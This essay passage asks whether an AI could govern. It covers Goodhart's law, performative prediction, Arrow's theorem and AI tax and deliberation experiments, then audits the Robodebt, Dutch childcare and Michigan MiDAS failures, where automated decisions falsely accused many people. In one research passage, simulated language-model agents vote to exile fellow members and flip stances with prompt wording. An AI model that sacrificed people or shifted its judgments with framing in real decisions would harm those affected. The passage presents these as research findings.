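Hayek worried that official statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality. The American political scientist James C. Scott thought the problem went further, because states often change the world to match their statistics. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he used the word "legibility" for the ways a state makes a society easier to read from a distance. A village may have dozens of customs about who can graze animals where, and in which month. A tax office doesn't need these details, so surveyors draw a map with one owner for each plot. Courts then enforce the map, and after a generation the villagers use the land as the map shows.

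Scott's main example is German forestry from the late eighteenth century. Officials wanted to know how much timber a forest would yield because timber brought in revenue. Foresters cleared mixed woodland and planted straight rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, which a clerk could easily count. The first crop did very well, but later crops often did badly because the undergrowth, dead wood, insects and birds that nobody had counted had been keeping the soil fertile. Villagers had also used the old forest for fodder, firewood and medicines, none of which appeared in the accounts.

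Modern AI removes one reason for simplifying. A nineteenth-century ministry needed tables because its clerks couldn't read descriptions of ten thousand woods. An AI system can read them all and look at photographs of every tree. People could describe their circumstances in their own words instead of ticking a box, which might prevent some errors in individual cases.

But an AI ruler would still have to decide what it wanted from the forest, and it would ignore anything missing from both its records and its goal. It might also prefer straight rows because they are easier to manage. The Prussian foresters could see that there were birds in the wood, but they didn't know that the birds mattered, and they would not have learned this just by seeing more clearly.

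### A population that answers back

Unlike trees managed by a forester, people change their behavior to avoid a ruler's demands. France once taxed houses by their number of doors and windows, which an assessor could count from the street. The count was a reasonable guide to the owner's wealth until people began building with fewer windows, which also made homes darker and less healthy.

The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, in work on monetary policy. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. Soviet factories had output targets, and Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) observes that a manager under such a target does better with ten million defective products than with 9,999,999 excellent ones. The review describes this as a secondary fault of the Soviet system, whose main problem was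 getting goods to the places that could use them.

A measure can fail even when nobody is cheating. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas argued, in what is now called the Lucas critique, that patterns in past data depend on what people expected the government to do, so they may disappear when the government changes its policy. Suppose the records show that firms hire more workers in years when prices rise unexpectedly. If the government then raises prices every year to create jobs, firms will soon expect it and won't hire extra workers. More data from before the change would only make the government more confident in the wrong answer.

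*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) turns the idea into a precise theory. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the thing it predicts. For example, a bank charges a borrower more interest because it thinks she is likely to default, which makes her more likely to default. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on the new data, but people react to the new model too, so the bank must retrain again, and this may never end.

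It ends if the model reaches a stable point. Let θ stand for the settings of a model, D(θ) for the data that people produce once somebody acts on that model, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the penalty when the model meets a case Z. A model with settings θ* is performatively stable if

θ* = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z ~ D(θ*).

In words, the model has the smallest average error on the behaviour that it causes itself, so retraining gives back the same model.

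Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a single stable point if

e < γ/β.

Here e is the sensitivity of the population, meaning that a change of one unit in the model shifts the data by at most e units. The penalty must curve upwards by at least γ (strong convexity), and its slope must not change faster than β as the model or the data change (joint smoothness). If e is γ/β or larger, retraining can fail to settle. For squared error, a common penalty, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that e is less than 1.

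Suppose a government publishes a forecast of how many kilos of rice the average household will hoard. Households hoard 10 kilos anyway, plus e kilos for every kilo in the last forecast, because they fear that their neighbours will empty the shops. Each month the government sets its new forecast to the average hoard it has just observed. The first forecast is zero.

| Forecast | e = 0.5 | e = 1.2 |
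|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 15 | 22 |
| Third | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| Fourth | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| Tenth | 19.98 | 259.6 |

With e = 0.5 the forecasts settle at 20, since 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. With e = 1.2 they never settle, though in practice the shops would run out of rice. Even a stable, accurate forecast can do harm. When the government correctly forecasts 20 kilos, people hoard twice as much as they would have if it had published no forecast.

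Sometimes no stable point exists. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is always the opposite of the one the model gives the higher probability. Smugglers who could read the customs service's forecasts would behave this way, taking the south road whenever the service expected them on the north road. Collecting more data about smugglers won't help, but keeping the forecast secret might, at least until the smugglers can infer it from where the officers are posted.

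Better retraining methods help in some cases. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that a model which also learns from earlier rounds reaches a stable point in a broader class of problems. Averaging over past rounds can stabilize a population that overreacts in the opposite direction, like drivers who all leave the main road when they hear it will be busy. It would not help with the hoarders at e = 1.2, because their numbers only go up.

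A capable AI ruler wouldn't have to retrain blindly. If it knew how households respond to forecasts, it could work out a forecast's effect beforehand and decide not to publish it. But it can learn the value of e only by acting on people or watching somebody else do so, and e may change once people understand what the ruler is doing. They may also have their own AI systems to help them predict its next move. The ruler therefore can't finish learning about a population and has to keep revising what it knows as people adapt.

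### What frightened people report

Besides seeking their own advantage, subjects have another reason to mislead a ruler who can punish them for bad news. Shalizi notes that people will lie to planners about what they have and what they can produce, and that there is no good mathematical way to deal with this. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials who were afraid of missing their targets reported harvests far larger than the real ones. The state took its share based on these reports, and tens of millions of people starved.

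Repression also makes it harder for a dictator to know who supports him, because the people who hate him cheer as loudly as everyone else. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a theoretical study of autocracy from the University of Chicago, describes how this problem can reinforce itself. In its account, repression makes a dictator safer for the moment but gives him more to lose if he falls, so he cares more about having loyal subordinates than competent ones, and the loyal ones make worse decisions. A dictator can end up in an information bubble even if he acts rationally at every step.

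One view is that AI will solve autocrats' problem of finding out what their people think. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) cites the computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee's claim that data is the new oil and China the new OPEC. A state with over a billion citizens and few limits on surveillance can collect enormous amounts of data. If it can tell from people's purchases and messages whether they are content, it may not need elections or a free press to find out.

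Farrell and colleagues think AI is more likely to make things worse, though they accept that machine learning looks to autocrats like a solution. A model trained on what people write under censorship picks up the distortions that censorship causes. If the ruler acts on its results, the next round of data reflects his policy and prejudices even more strongly. Democracies have biased data too, but they also have newspapers and opposition parties that point out the mistakes. In an autocracy, the leaders may never learn of them.

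Both sides are probably right about different kinds of fact. A satellite can photograph a wheat field without relying on the local party secretary, and officials would have found it hard to invent the harvests of 1958 if satellites had been photographing the fields. AI makes such measurements easy to analyse. Opinions can't be photographed, and once people know that the ruler reads their messages, they write with the ruler in mind. More surveillance then only collects more messages written that way.

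An AI ruler might avoid some of a dictator's mistakes. It could read every report itself, so it would have less need to choose between loyal ministers and competent ones. It could also try to deter lying by auditing informants and penalizing those it caught. In one of Fernández Salguero's experiments, simulated informants did worse by exaggerating at random than by being honest once such a penalty was in place, though this tested only one way of lying. Penalties work best when the auditor can check the facts, and nobody can check whether people support the government as much as they claim.

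Democracies solve part of this problem with the secret ballot. People can vote against the government without fear because the government can't find out how they voted. An AI that watched everyone all the time would have difficulty keeping votes secret, and even more difficulty convincing people that they were.

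## How a ruler chooses between conflicting aims

An AI ruler would still have to choose between policies even if nobody lied to it, it knew what every hospital bed would cost, and it could predict exactly what each policy would do to each person. People who agree on all the facts may want different things.

### A vote that goes round in a circle

A country can afford only one of three things: a hospital (A), a flood wall (B) or a tax cut (C). Three groups of equal size rank them differently.

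| Group | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inland towns | A | B | C |
| The port | B | C | A |
| Farmers | C | A | B |

The AI compares the options two at a time. The towns and the farmers prefer A to B, so A beats B by two to one. The towns and the port prefer B to C, so B beats C by the same margin. But the port and the farmers prefer C to A, so C beats A. Whichever option the AI picks, there is another that two-thirds of the population prefers. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of voting in 1785. The AI already has everyone's ranking right, so better polling wouldn't help.

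A parliament could still reach a decision by voting on two of the options and then putting the winner against the third. If it starts with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B against C, A wins overall, and if it starts with C against A, B wins overall. The option left out of the first vote wins every time, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the result, even if that is an AI that only organises them.

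### Arrow's theorem

The American economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether some other procedure could do better. He wanted a way to turn people's rankings into one ranking for the whole society, and he set conditions that look modest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) presents them in what is now the standard form. In plain words, they are:

- The procedure works for any combination of rankings that people might hold.
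- It always ranks the options from better to worse. Ties are allowed, but circles are not.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, the final ranking puts it higher.
- The order of two options in the final ranking depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of a third.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail whatever everybody else wants.

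Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are at least three options. Majority voting on pairs of options meets all of them except the ban on cycles, because it can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

Ordinary elections violate the fourth condition. Suppose 34% of voters rank the hospital first, and everyone else ranks it last but splits evenly between the wall and the tax cut. If officials count only first choices, the hospital wins. If somebody then withdraws the tax cut, its supporters switch to the wall, which beats the hospital by 66 to 34 even though no voter has changed how they rank the two.

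An AI could meet the other four conditions by always adopting one citizen's ranking, but that would make the citizen a dictator. If it imposed a fixed ranking of its own, it would break the third condition whenever everybody disagreed with it. Under the theorem, an AI can still choose, as kings did, but it can't truthfully present its choice as the only ranking that a fair procedure could have produced from the people's rankings.

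Circles may also be fairly uncommon. If the options lie along a line, such as tax rates from low to high, and each person likes a rate less the further it is from her favourite, the middle voter's favourite beats every other rate in a head-to-head majority vote. Discussion may help people see a question along one such line. Choices among hospitals, walls and tax cuts are harder to place on one line.

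### Ten, ten and one

The procedures Arrow studied use only the order in which people rank options. He thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's, because nobody can say how much of one makes up for a loss of the other. In December 2026 the blogger Koenfucius published an interview with Anthropic's AI model Claude about governing. One of its answers was that Arrow's result would not apply if happiness had a common unit, and that a superintelligence would then be the ideal accountant, but that no such unit exists.

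Even if the AI found a unit for measuring well-being, the unit alone wouldn't be enough to choose between a policy that gives three people 10, 10 and 1 units and one that gives them 6, 6 and 6.

| Test | 10, 10, 1 | 6, 6, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Total well-being | 21 | 18 |
| Well-being of the worst-off person | 1 | 6 |
| Votes, if each person votes for more | 2 | 1 |

A utilitarian, who maximises the total, chooses the unequal policy, and so does the majority. Someone who puts the worst-off first, as the philosopher John Rawls is often taken to recommend, chooses the equal one. Many people are somewhere in between, and might count each unit that goes to the third person w times. The unequal policy then scores 20 + w and the equal policy 12 + 6w, so the equal policy is better if w is more than 1.6. Measuring people's well-being would not show whether w should be 1.5 or 1.7.

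### Taxes set by a machine

Researchers have given AI systems small versions of this job. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes an AI planner that set income tax rates in a simulated economy of four or ten workers. The workers gathered wood and stone, traded, and earned money by building houses. The planner could change the rates at the start of each of ten tax years, and the simulation divided the revenue equally among the workers. The workers and the planner learned by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error guided by a numerical score. A worker's score rose with after-tax income and fell with labour.

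The planner's score was the welfare of the whole society, measured either as average well-being, with extra weight for workers on low incomes, or as equality multiplied by productivity. The main comparison was with economist Emmanuel Saez's well-known formula for optimal taxes. With four workers, the AI's taxes did about 8% better than the formula on weighted well-being and 12% better on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The AI's taxes did better even though high earners learned to shift income between years to pay less tax.

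How the other tax systems in the study ranked depended on the definition. Saez's formula always beat a simplified version of American federal taxes on weighted well-being, but it often lost to them on equality times productivity. The planner couldn't have found the right definition by experiment, because it needed a definition to score its experiments. Zheng and colleagues cautioned that the results were not ready to be used as real policy, and a follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), also declined to endorse its learned policies for actual policymaking.

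Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, replaced the simple workers with 100 copies of a small language model, each given a short biography and a skill level based on American census data. Another copy set the taxes, and its rates scored 93% higher on social welfare than the actual federal rates of 2024. A conventional search that started from the AI's rates reached 114%. But each worker's score included a penalty if the language model judged that its character was dissatisfied with the taxes, so the 93% gain partly reflects those judgments.

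Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the planner every year. In a society of three, two workers kept putting each other in charge, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. Each planner had won a fair majority, but the outcome was much like 10, 10 and 1.

### Rules that people vote for

Another approach is to use people's votes as the score. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used a four-player game. In each of ten rounds, one player received ten coins and the other three each received the same number, between two and ten. Each player chose how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among the players. If the rule splits the fund equally, each coin a player contributes returns only 0.4 coins to that player, so everyone is tempted to keep their coins and benefit from what the others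 contribute.

The researchers trained neural networks to imitate human players, and an AI then learned a rule that would win the imitators' votes. New human players tried both the AI's rule and a rival rule, then voted on which to play again for money.

| Rival to the AI's rule | Vote for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Split the fund equally | 66.2% |
| Give each player what their own coins earned | 60.8% |
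| Pay according to the share of their coins that players put in | 54.5% |
| Human referees, paid for each vote they won | 63.3% |

The AI's rule also paid players according to the share of their coins they put in, but it gave almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half. When players' starting coins were most unequal, it did no better than the simpler version. Koster and colleagues also trained a rule on perfectly self-interested simulated players. That rule neglected the rich player, who stopped contributing, and 57.2% of the human players preferred the rule trained on human behaviour.

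This is good evidence that a machine can find a policy that most people like, including one human referees had missed. But the researchers chose winning votes as the aim. A majority in a real country might vote to take a minority's savings, and that would be a success by this measure. The players also had only small sums at stake and could soon leave the game.

### Drafting common ground

An AI might also help people reduce their disagreement before anyone counts votes. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system treats these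 predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winning drafts. The members criticise the statement they like best, and the system revises it.

The study's 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The researchers replicated the findings with a representative sample of the British population. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) add in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion, while the revised ones gave minority views more than proportional weight.

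Somebody had to choose how the system combines rankings. It uses the Schulze method, which gives up Arrow's fourth condition, so adding a draft can change which of two others ranks higher. Researchers on an earlier version tried scoring drafts by everyone's approval and by the approval of the most dissatisfied member alone, which is the same choice as the earlier one between 10, 10, 1 and 6, 6, 6. The statements also didn't bind anybody, and people may agree on a paragraph more easily than on who pays for a flood wall.

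Some critics object to making consensus the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system which optimises for consensus may conflict with real deliberation, and that Habermas never wanted people to steer discussion towards consensus. Oleart and Palomo Hernández add that such technical fixes take the politics out of political questions.

The groups had at most five members. To include a thousand people, Tessler and colleagues suggest a hundred virtual tables of ten. The system would look for common ground at each table, then among the tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. This makes the process easier to check, but layers can distort the result. If six out of ten were enough to prevail at every level, then 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 well-placed residents could outvote the other 784. Looking for agreement instead of majorities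 should reduce this danger, though nobody has shown that doing so removes it. People would also have to keep reading and replying, and *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives do this for them.

### Societies of language models

In newer experiments, AI agents make laws for one another. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, put five language-model agents in charge of a simulated fishery for twelve rounds. An agent starved if it couldn't obtain seven units of fish in a round or make up the difference from savings. The agents could write laws as short computer programs, test them and vote on them, and the simulation enforced the laws that passed. Rehm ran each version 40 times, using eight models.

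When fish were plentiful, 75% of communities with self-government lasted all twelve rounds without anybody starving, compared with 52.5% of those without it. This difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In the harshest version, the lake shrank until it could feed only four of the five agents, and survival fell to 2.5% with self-government and zero without it. The agents often proposed laws to exile a member but almost never passed them. Survival rose to 15% when one agent made the laws alone, but the increase could have been chance.

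Two other changes each raised survival in the harshest version to 27.5%, or eleven communities out of 40. When the models could reason at greater length, all eleven survived by removing members. When the community had a reserve of 100 units, ten of the eleven kept all five members. A ruler that looked only at the survival score would have no reason to prefer either result, but most people would much rather live in a community that shared its savings than in one that threw somebody out.

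The agents' choices between these aims were not very stable. In a separate test, the same exile law passed 8% of the time when the ballot named the victim and 55% when the removal was in the future. Changing one sentence in the instructions raised agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. If an AI government behaved like this, whoever worded its questions would have a good deal of power over it.

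Probably none of these societies can predict how a human population would respond to a law. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) had 100 agents run the economy of a simulated Nepalese town for up to 26 weeks. They gave 20 of the agents 5,000 rupees each, and about 97% of the money was unspent after thirteen simulated days. Human households typically spend between 20% and 50% of a windfall, though probably over more than two weeks. A twelvefold rise in tourist arrivals more than quadrupled business revenue but left wages almost unchanged. Replacing the language model changed every result the researchers measured, so the findings are more about particular models than about towns.

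*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compares agents with people in classic experiments. In a game much like Koster's, eight of eleven models made first contributions close to those of humans. But the agents' contributions didn't decline over time the way humans' do. Letting players pay to punish one another raises contributions in human groups, but it lowered them in four of the nine models that could be compared. The paper concludes that researchers can't defend using such societies to estimate the effect of an institution, which is what a government would be doing if it tested a tax on simulated citizens.

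### Who writes the principles

In all of these experiments, researchers supplied the aim or the rules for choosing one. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes that the public do this instead. The AI company Anthropic already trains its models on a written list of principles, a method it calls Constitutional AI. Abiri, a legal scholar, objects that a private company has no mandate to write the list, and suggests that each country write its own, which every advanced model used there would have to follow.

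After a campaign of public education, citizens would put forward ideas at hearings and assemblies. A small group of experts, officials and representatives of interested parties would then draft the principles, largely in private so that they could bargain. The public would debate the draft and ratify it, perhaps by referendum. AI courts would hear complaints that a system had broken the principles, and their rulings would become precedents for training later models. For example, a court might rule that a lending system had treated minority neighbourhoods unfairly, and developers would include the case in the training data.

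Whether this moves the final choice to the drafters depends on what happens if the public rejects the draft. Let A, B and C now be three possible constitutions, with the same three groups of voters. If A is already in force, the drafters can replace it with C but not with B, because two-thirds of voters prefer A to B. But if the country has no AI constitution yet, and everybody would rather have any of the three than none, whichever one the drafters offer will pass. A country's first AI constitution could easily be in this position. Voters could choose among several drafts instead, but then two-thirds of them would again prefer some other draft to whichever one won.

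Drafters who disagree may also settle for wording that everyone can accept, such as a duty to treat people fairly. Supporters of 10, 10, 1 and of 6, 6, 6 would both call their policy fair, and an AI court would have to decide between them. Abiri accepts that developers can't retrain models constantly and that individual decisions would remain hard to explain. A farmer who won her case might therefore have to keep dealing with the model that had wronged her until it was replaced.

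Much of the choice therefore moves to drafters and judges, as it does under ordinary constitutions. Drafters who need public approval are still easier to control than a company's staff. An AI under this plan would receive its ranking of aims from humans, so on this point it would be an official rather than a sovereign.

### Whether this counts against AI rule

One conclusion is that this problem is not specific to AI, since Arrow's theorem applies to any procedure, whether a parliament or a computer carries it out. The political scientist William Riker used the theorem to argue that government by the will of the people is incoherent, while his critics think Arrow's conditions are too strict. Neither view favours human rulers over machines. Societies still make such choices out of practical necessity, often through disorganised processes, according to an essay from the Institute for New Economic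 Thinking. An AI might do this better by searching for a fourth option that all three groups prefer.

The other conclusion is that politics is a continuing contest that no optimiser can complete. On this view, people partly work out what they want by arguing about it, so there is no finished set of preferences for a machine to collect. Abiri draws on a similar idea from the legal scholars Robert Post and Reva Siegel, who think that constitutional principles get their meaning from a long argument between courts and popular movements. Losing is also easier to bear if it isn't final. When preferences form a circle, a majority always prefers some other policy to the current one, so the port may lose this year and win after the next election. If an AI fixed w at 1.5 and maximised the result for ever, the losers would have no later chance to win.

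The first conclusion seems right about the theorem, since a cabinet facing the conflicting aims of the towns, the port and the farmers has no better answer than an AI does. The second is a strong objection to any ruler, human or AI, whose aims nobody can reopen. It doesn't apply to an AI whose aims voters reset every few years, though such an AI would be taking its aims from the voters. An AI could also keep the final choice and still listen to argument, as some kings heard petitions. People would then continue the contest by trying to persuade the ruler.

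## What happened when governments let software decide cases

After a government chooses the flood wall over the hospital, it still has to collect taxes from each household to pay for it. Bodin's kings used officials for this. Modern governments also use software, most of it much simpler than the AI systems of 2026. In three cases with disastrous results, official reviews recorded what the software did and what people did.

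### From a record to a demand

A typical automated decision about a welfare claim goes through five stages, and officials used to have some discretion at each one.

| Stage | What the software does | What an official used to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Copies records from employers, banks or other agencies | Whether the record is right, and whom to ask if it looks odd |
| Rule or score | Applies a formula, or estimates the risk that the claim is false | Whether a mismatch is fraud, a slip or nothing at all |
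| Notice | Sends a letter and starts a deadline | Whether the person has received the letter and understood it |
| Enforcement | Cuts payments, takes tax refunds or alerts a debt collector | Whether to wait, accept instalments or drop a small debt |
| Appeal | Supplies the record of the decision | Whether the decision was wrong |

A rule, such as one that lowers benefits for anyone who earns above a limit, gives a definite answer once the facts are known, while a score is only an estimate, such as a 70% chance that a claim contains an error.

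### Robodebt

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but employers report earnings to the tax office for a longer period, often a year. Under the scheme now known as Robodebt, software divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights and treated each share as the person's income for that fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the other half. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. The system averages this over 26 fortnights and assigns her A$1,000 for each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. It then flags her income as undeclared and issues a demand for some of the benefits back.

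The government had compared tax and welfare records for years, but only to select files for compliance officers to check. The officers reviewed about 20,000 a year, reading each file, contacting the person and, if necessary, asking the employer for details. Robodebt instead took up 866,857 mismatches from three past years and left people to prove that they owed nothing, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). By late 2016 the scheme was sending 20,000 notices a week.

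People had to account for earnings from up to five years before, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Many letters went to old addresses, and if a person didn't reply, the system averaged their income and raised a debt against them. By January 2017 it had done this to 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online scheme.

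The department had good reason to expect errors. In a 2014 analysis, just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand, according to a summary of the commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Some of the people affected still owed money, but a different amount.

The software did the division correctly, but the department used the result as proof of a debt, which the law didn't allow. Government lawyers had warned of this in 2014, but officials removed the references to averaging from the proposal that went to Cabinet. When tribunal members later ruled that averaging couldn't prove a debt, the department corrected those cases and kept using averaging in the rest. The commission also found that officials had misled the ombudsman.

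Even so, automation made the harm much worse. The commission called the removal of humans "a key factor in the harm it did", and compliance officers probably could not have made the same mistake 20,000 times a week.

*Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for the inquiry, estimated that the scheme had raised illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The scheme began to collapse in November 2019, when the minister stopped debts based on averaging alone and the Federal Court declared that averaging could not establish a debt. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion. It had budgeted to save A$4.77 billion, but the commission put the net cost at A$565 million. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* adds that people received about A$112 million in compensation in 2022 and the court approved another A$475 million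 in June 2026.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim a childcare allowance from the tax administration. When the government designed the benefits system in 2004, its legal advisers recommended a hardship clause that would have let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases, but the cabinet refused. According to the summary in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the cabinet reasoned that the benefits office should operate like a machine and that exceptions would get in the way.

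After a Bulgarian gang defrauded other Dutch benefits, ministers demanded a tougher approach in 2013. The tax administration used a model trained on past correct and incorrect applications to pick out suspicious ones. One of its several dozen indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the data protection authority later found discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) points out that a neutral-looking feature such as a postcode can be correlated with ethnicity, so deleting the citizenship indicator might not have ended the discrimination.

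The model selected applications, and officials then checked them by hand. Families' financial ruin usually came from the next step, when officials could reclaim the whole year's allowance because a signature was missing or a parent had paid only part of her own share of the costs. A mother who had received €12,000 and fallen €200 short on her share might have to repay all €12,000. If officials also decided that she had been grossly negligent, she had to repay it in 24 equal monthly instalments of €500.

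Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a childcare provider, sometimes before looking at any individual parent. They assumed that about 80% of the parents in these groups were in the wrong. The inquiry found no figures to support this estimate, and there is no reliable overall error rate for the scandal.

No statute clearly required officials to reclaim everything. In 2009 the state's lawyer advised that they could reduce the allowance in proportion to the error and should judge each case on its merits. The tax administration chose the strict reading, and the highest administrative court accepted it until October 2019. The administration had a financial reason to be strict, because it received €25 million for extra checks and had to recover that sum every year by reducing incorrect payments.

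The Dutch government resigned over the child benefits scandal in January 2021. DutchNews' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021) reported that at least 10,000 people had been labelled as fraudsters and that each family had been promised at least €30,000, a total of at least €300 million. Later estimates of the number of victims reached about 26,000. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024) reported that authorities removed hundreds of children from their parents' homes.

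The model was responsible for only part of what people often describe as a scandal about an algorithm. It unfairly directed suspicion at foreigners. Officials, ministers and judges turned small mistakes, such as missing signatures, into ruinous debts, and a perfectly accurate model would have found even more of those mistakes.

### Michigan's fraud detector

The software was more directly at fault in Michigan. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a US$47 million system called MiDAS to detect fraud. In many cases it also made the finding and set the penalty with no human involvement. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes a data-import fault that meant MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed.

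Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that 53,633 cases were flagged and that 93% of the fraud findings the state had re-examined by then were wrong. MiDAS had decided the re-examined cases alone. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reviewed 14,454 of them by May 2017 and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%.

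Findings with human involvement had fewer errors, but almost half were still reversed. The main reason was a practice that the staff and the software shared. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had spread a worker's wages evenly over a three-month quarter and concluded that she was working in weeks when she claimed benefits. Robodebt made the same mistake on a larger scale. Without the wage-averaging cases, the reversal rate would have been about 13%. Some of the workers in those cases may have committed fraud, because the agency reversed such a finding whenever the employer didn't provide weekly figures.

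Appeals didn't protect people well either. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding, but poor notices had kept people from appealing in time. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported that the backlog of appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015.

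The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015. It eventually refunded about US$21 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to a further US$20 million settlement. The import fault was a software failure, but officials had chosen the wage rule, sent the inadequate notices and let the system punish people without checking its decisions.

### Why a good detector can accuse mostly innocent people

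A fraud detector can produce many false accusations even without faults of this kind. Suppose a country has 5 million claimants, 1% of whom are committing fraud, and its detector is right 95% of the time for both the guilty and the innocent.

| | Guilty | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 50,000 | 4,950,000 |
| Flagged by the detector | 47,500 | 247,500 |
| Still flagged after an equally good, independent check | 45,125 | 12,375 |

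The detector wrongly flags only one in twenty innocent people, but there are 99 innocent people for every guilty one, so about 84% of the 295,000 people it flags are innocent. Even if it were right 99% of the time, half of the people it flagged would be innocent.

The detector is still useful for deciding where to look, because someone it flags is about sixteen times as likely to be guilty as a claimant chosen at random. But it is a mistake to treat the flag as a verdict. A second check of the same quality brings the innocent share of people flagged by both down to about 22%, provided that its mistakes are independent of the first check's. An official who looks at the same faulty record, or trusts the score, will tend to repeat the detector's mistakes.

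Fraud rates vary, but the Australian commission heard evidence that fraud in the welfare system was minuscule. When fraud is rarer, a larger share of the people a detector accuses are innocent.

### Are human officials any better?

Software should be compared with real officials, who are often inconsistent. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that Colombians seeking asylum in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. Software that applied one rule to everyone would at least remove the effect of which judge hears a case, although it could give everyone the wrong answer.

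The best-known evidence in favour of algorithms concerns bail. American judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail, partly by predicting whether they will come to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on New York City cases and simulated the results if it had made the decisions. Missed court dates would have fallen by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. The algorithm could achieve such gains while also reducing racial disparities.

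These are estimates of what was possible. Nobody knows whether the defendants judges jailed would have come to court, so the researchers had to infer it, partly by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. Judges may also care about things the algorithm didn't count, such as a defendant's job or children.

When real courts have used risk scores, the gains have been smaller. Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied Kentucky, which began requiring judges to consider a score in 2011. Releases rose slightly, but the effect faded as judges went back to their old habits. The judges may have ignored good advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) supports that reading, since 90% of the judges it covered did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, though the other 10% did better.

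Some algorithms are no more accurate than ordinary people, though. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid tested how well COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts, predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and compared it with people recruited online who had no special training. COMPAS was right 65% of the time, and the pooled guesses of small groups of these people were right 67% of the time.

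The evidence therefore supports using algorithms for narrow predictions that someone can later check, such as whether a defendant will come to court. It offers little support for letting them decide whether to excuse a mother's missing signature, because no later event would show whether the decision was right.

The most developed legal case for automation is *Regulating by Robot* (2017), in which the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that American agencies can use machine learning without breaking the main rules of administrative law. Due process requires courts to weigh what a person stands to lose, the risk of error and the cost of more safeguards, so an accurate system might pass where a slow and erratic hearing would not. Congress must also give an agency a guiding principle when it delegates power, and an algorithm cannot run without an exact goal.

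This argument seems right, but it depends on someone testing the system's accuracy before relying on it, which Michigan evidently failed to do. It also assumes that human officials choose the goal and stay in charge, so it supports automated officials only under a human government.

### Where software decides in late 2026

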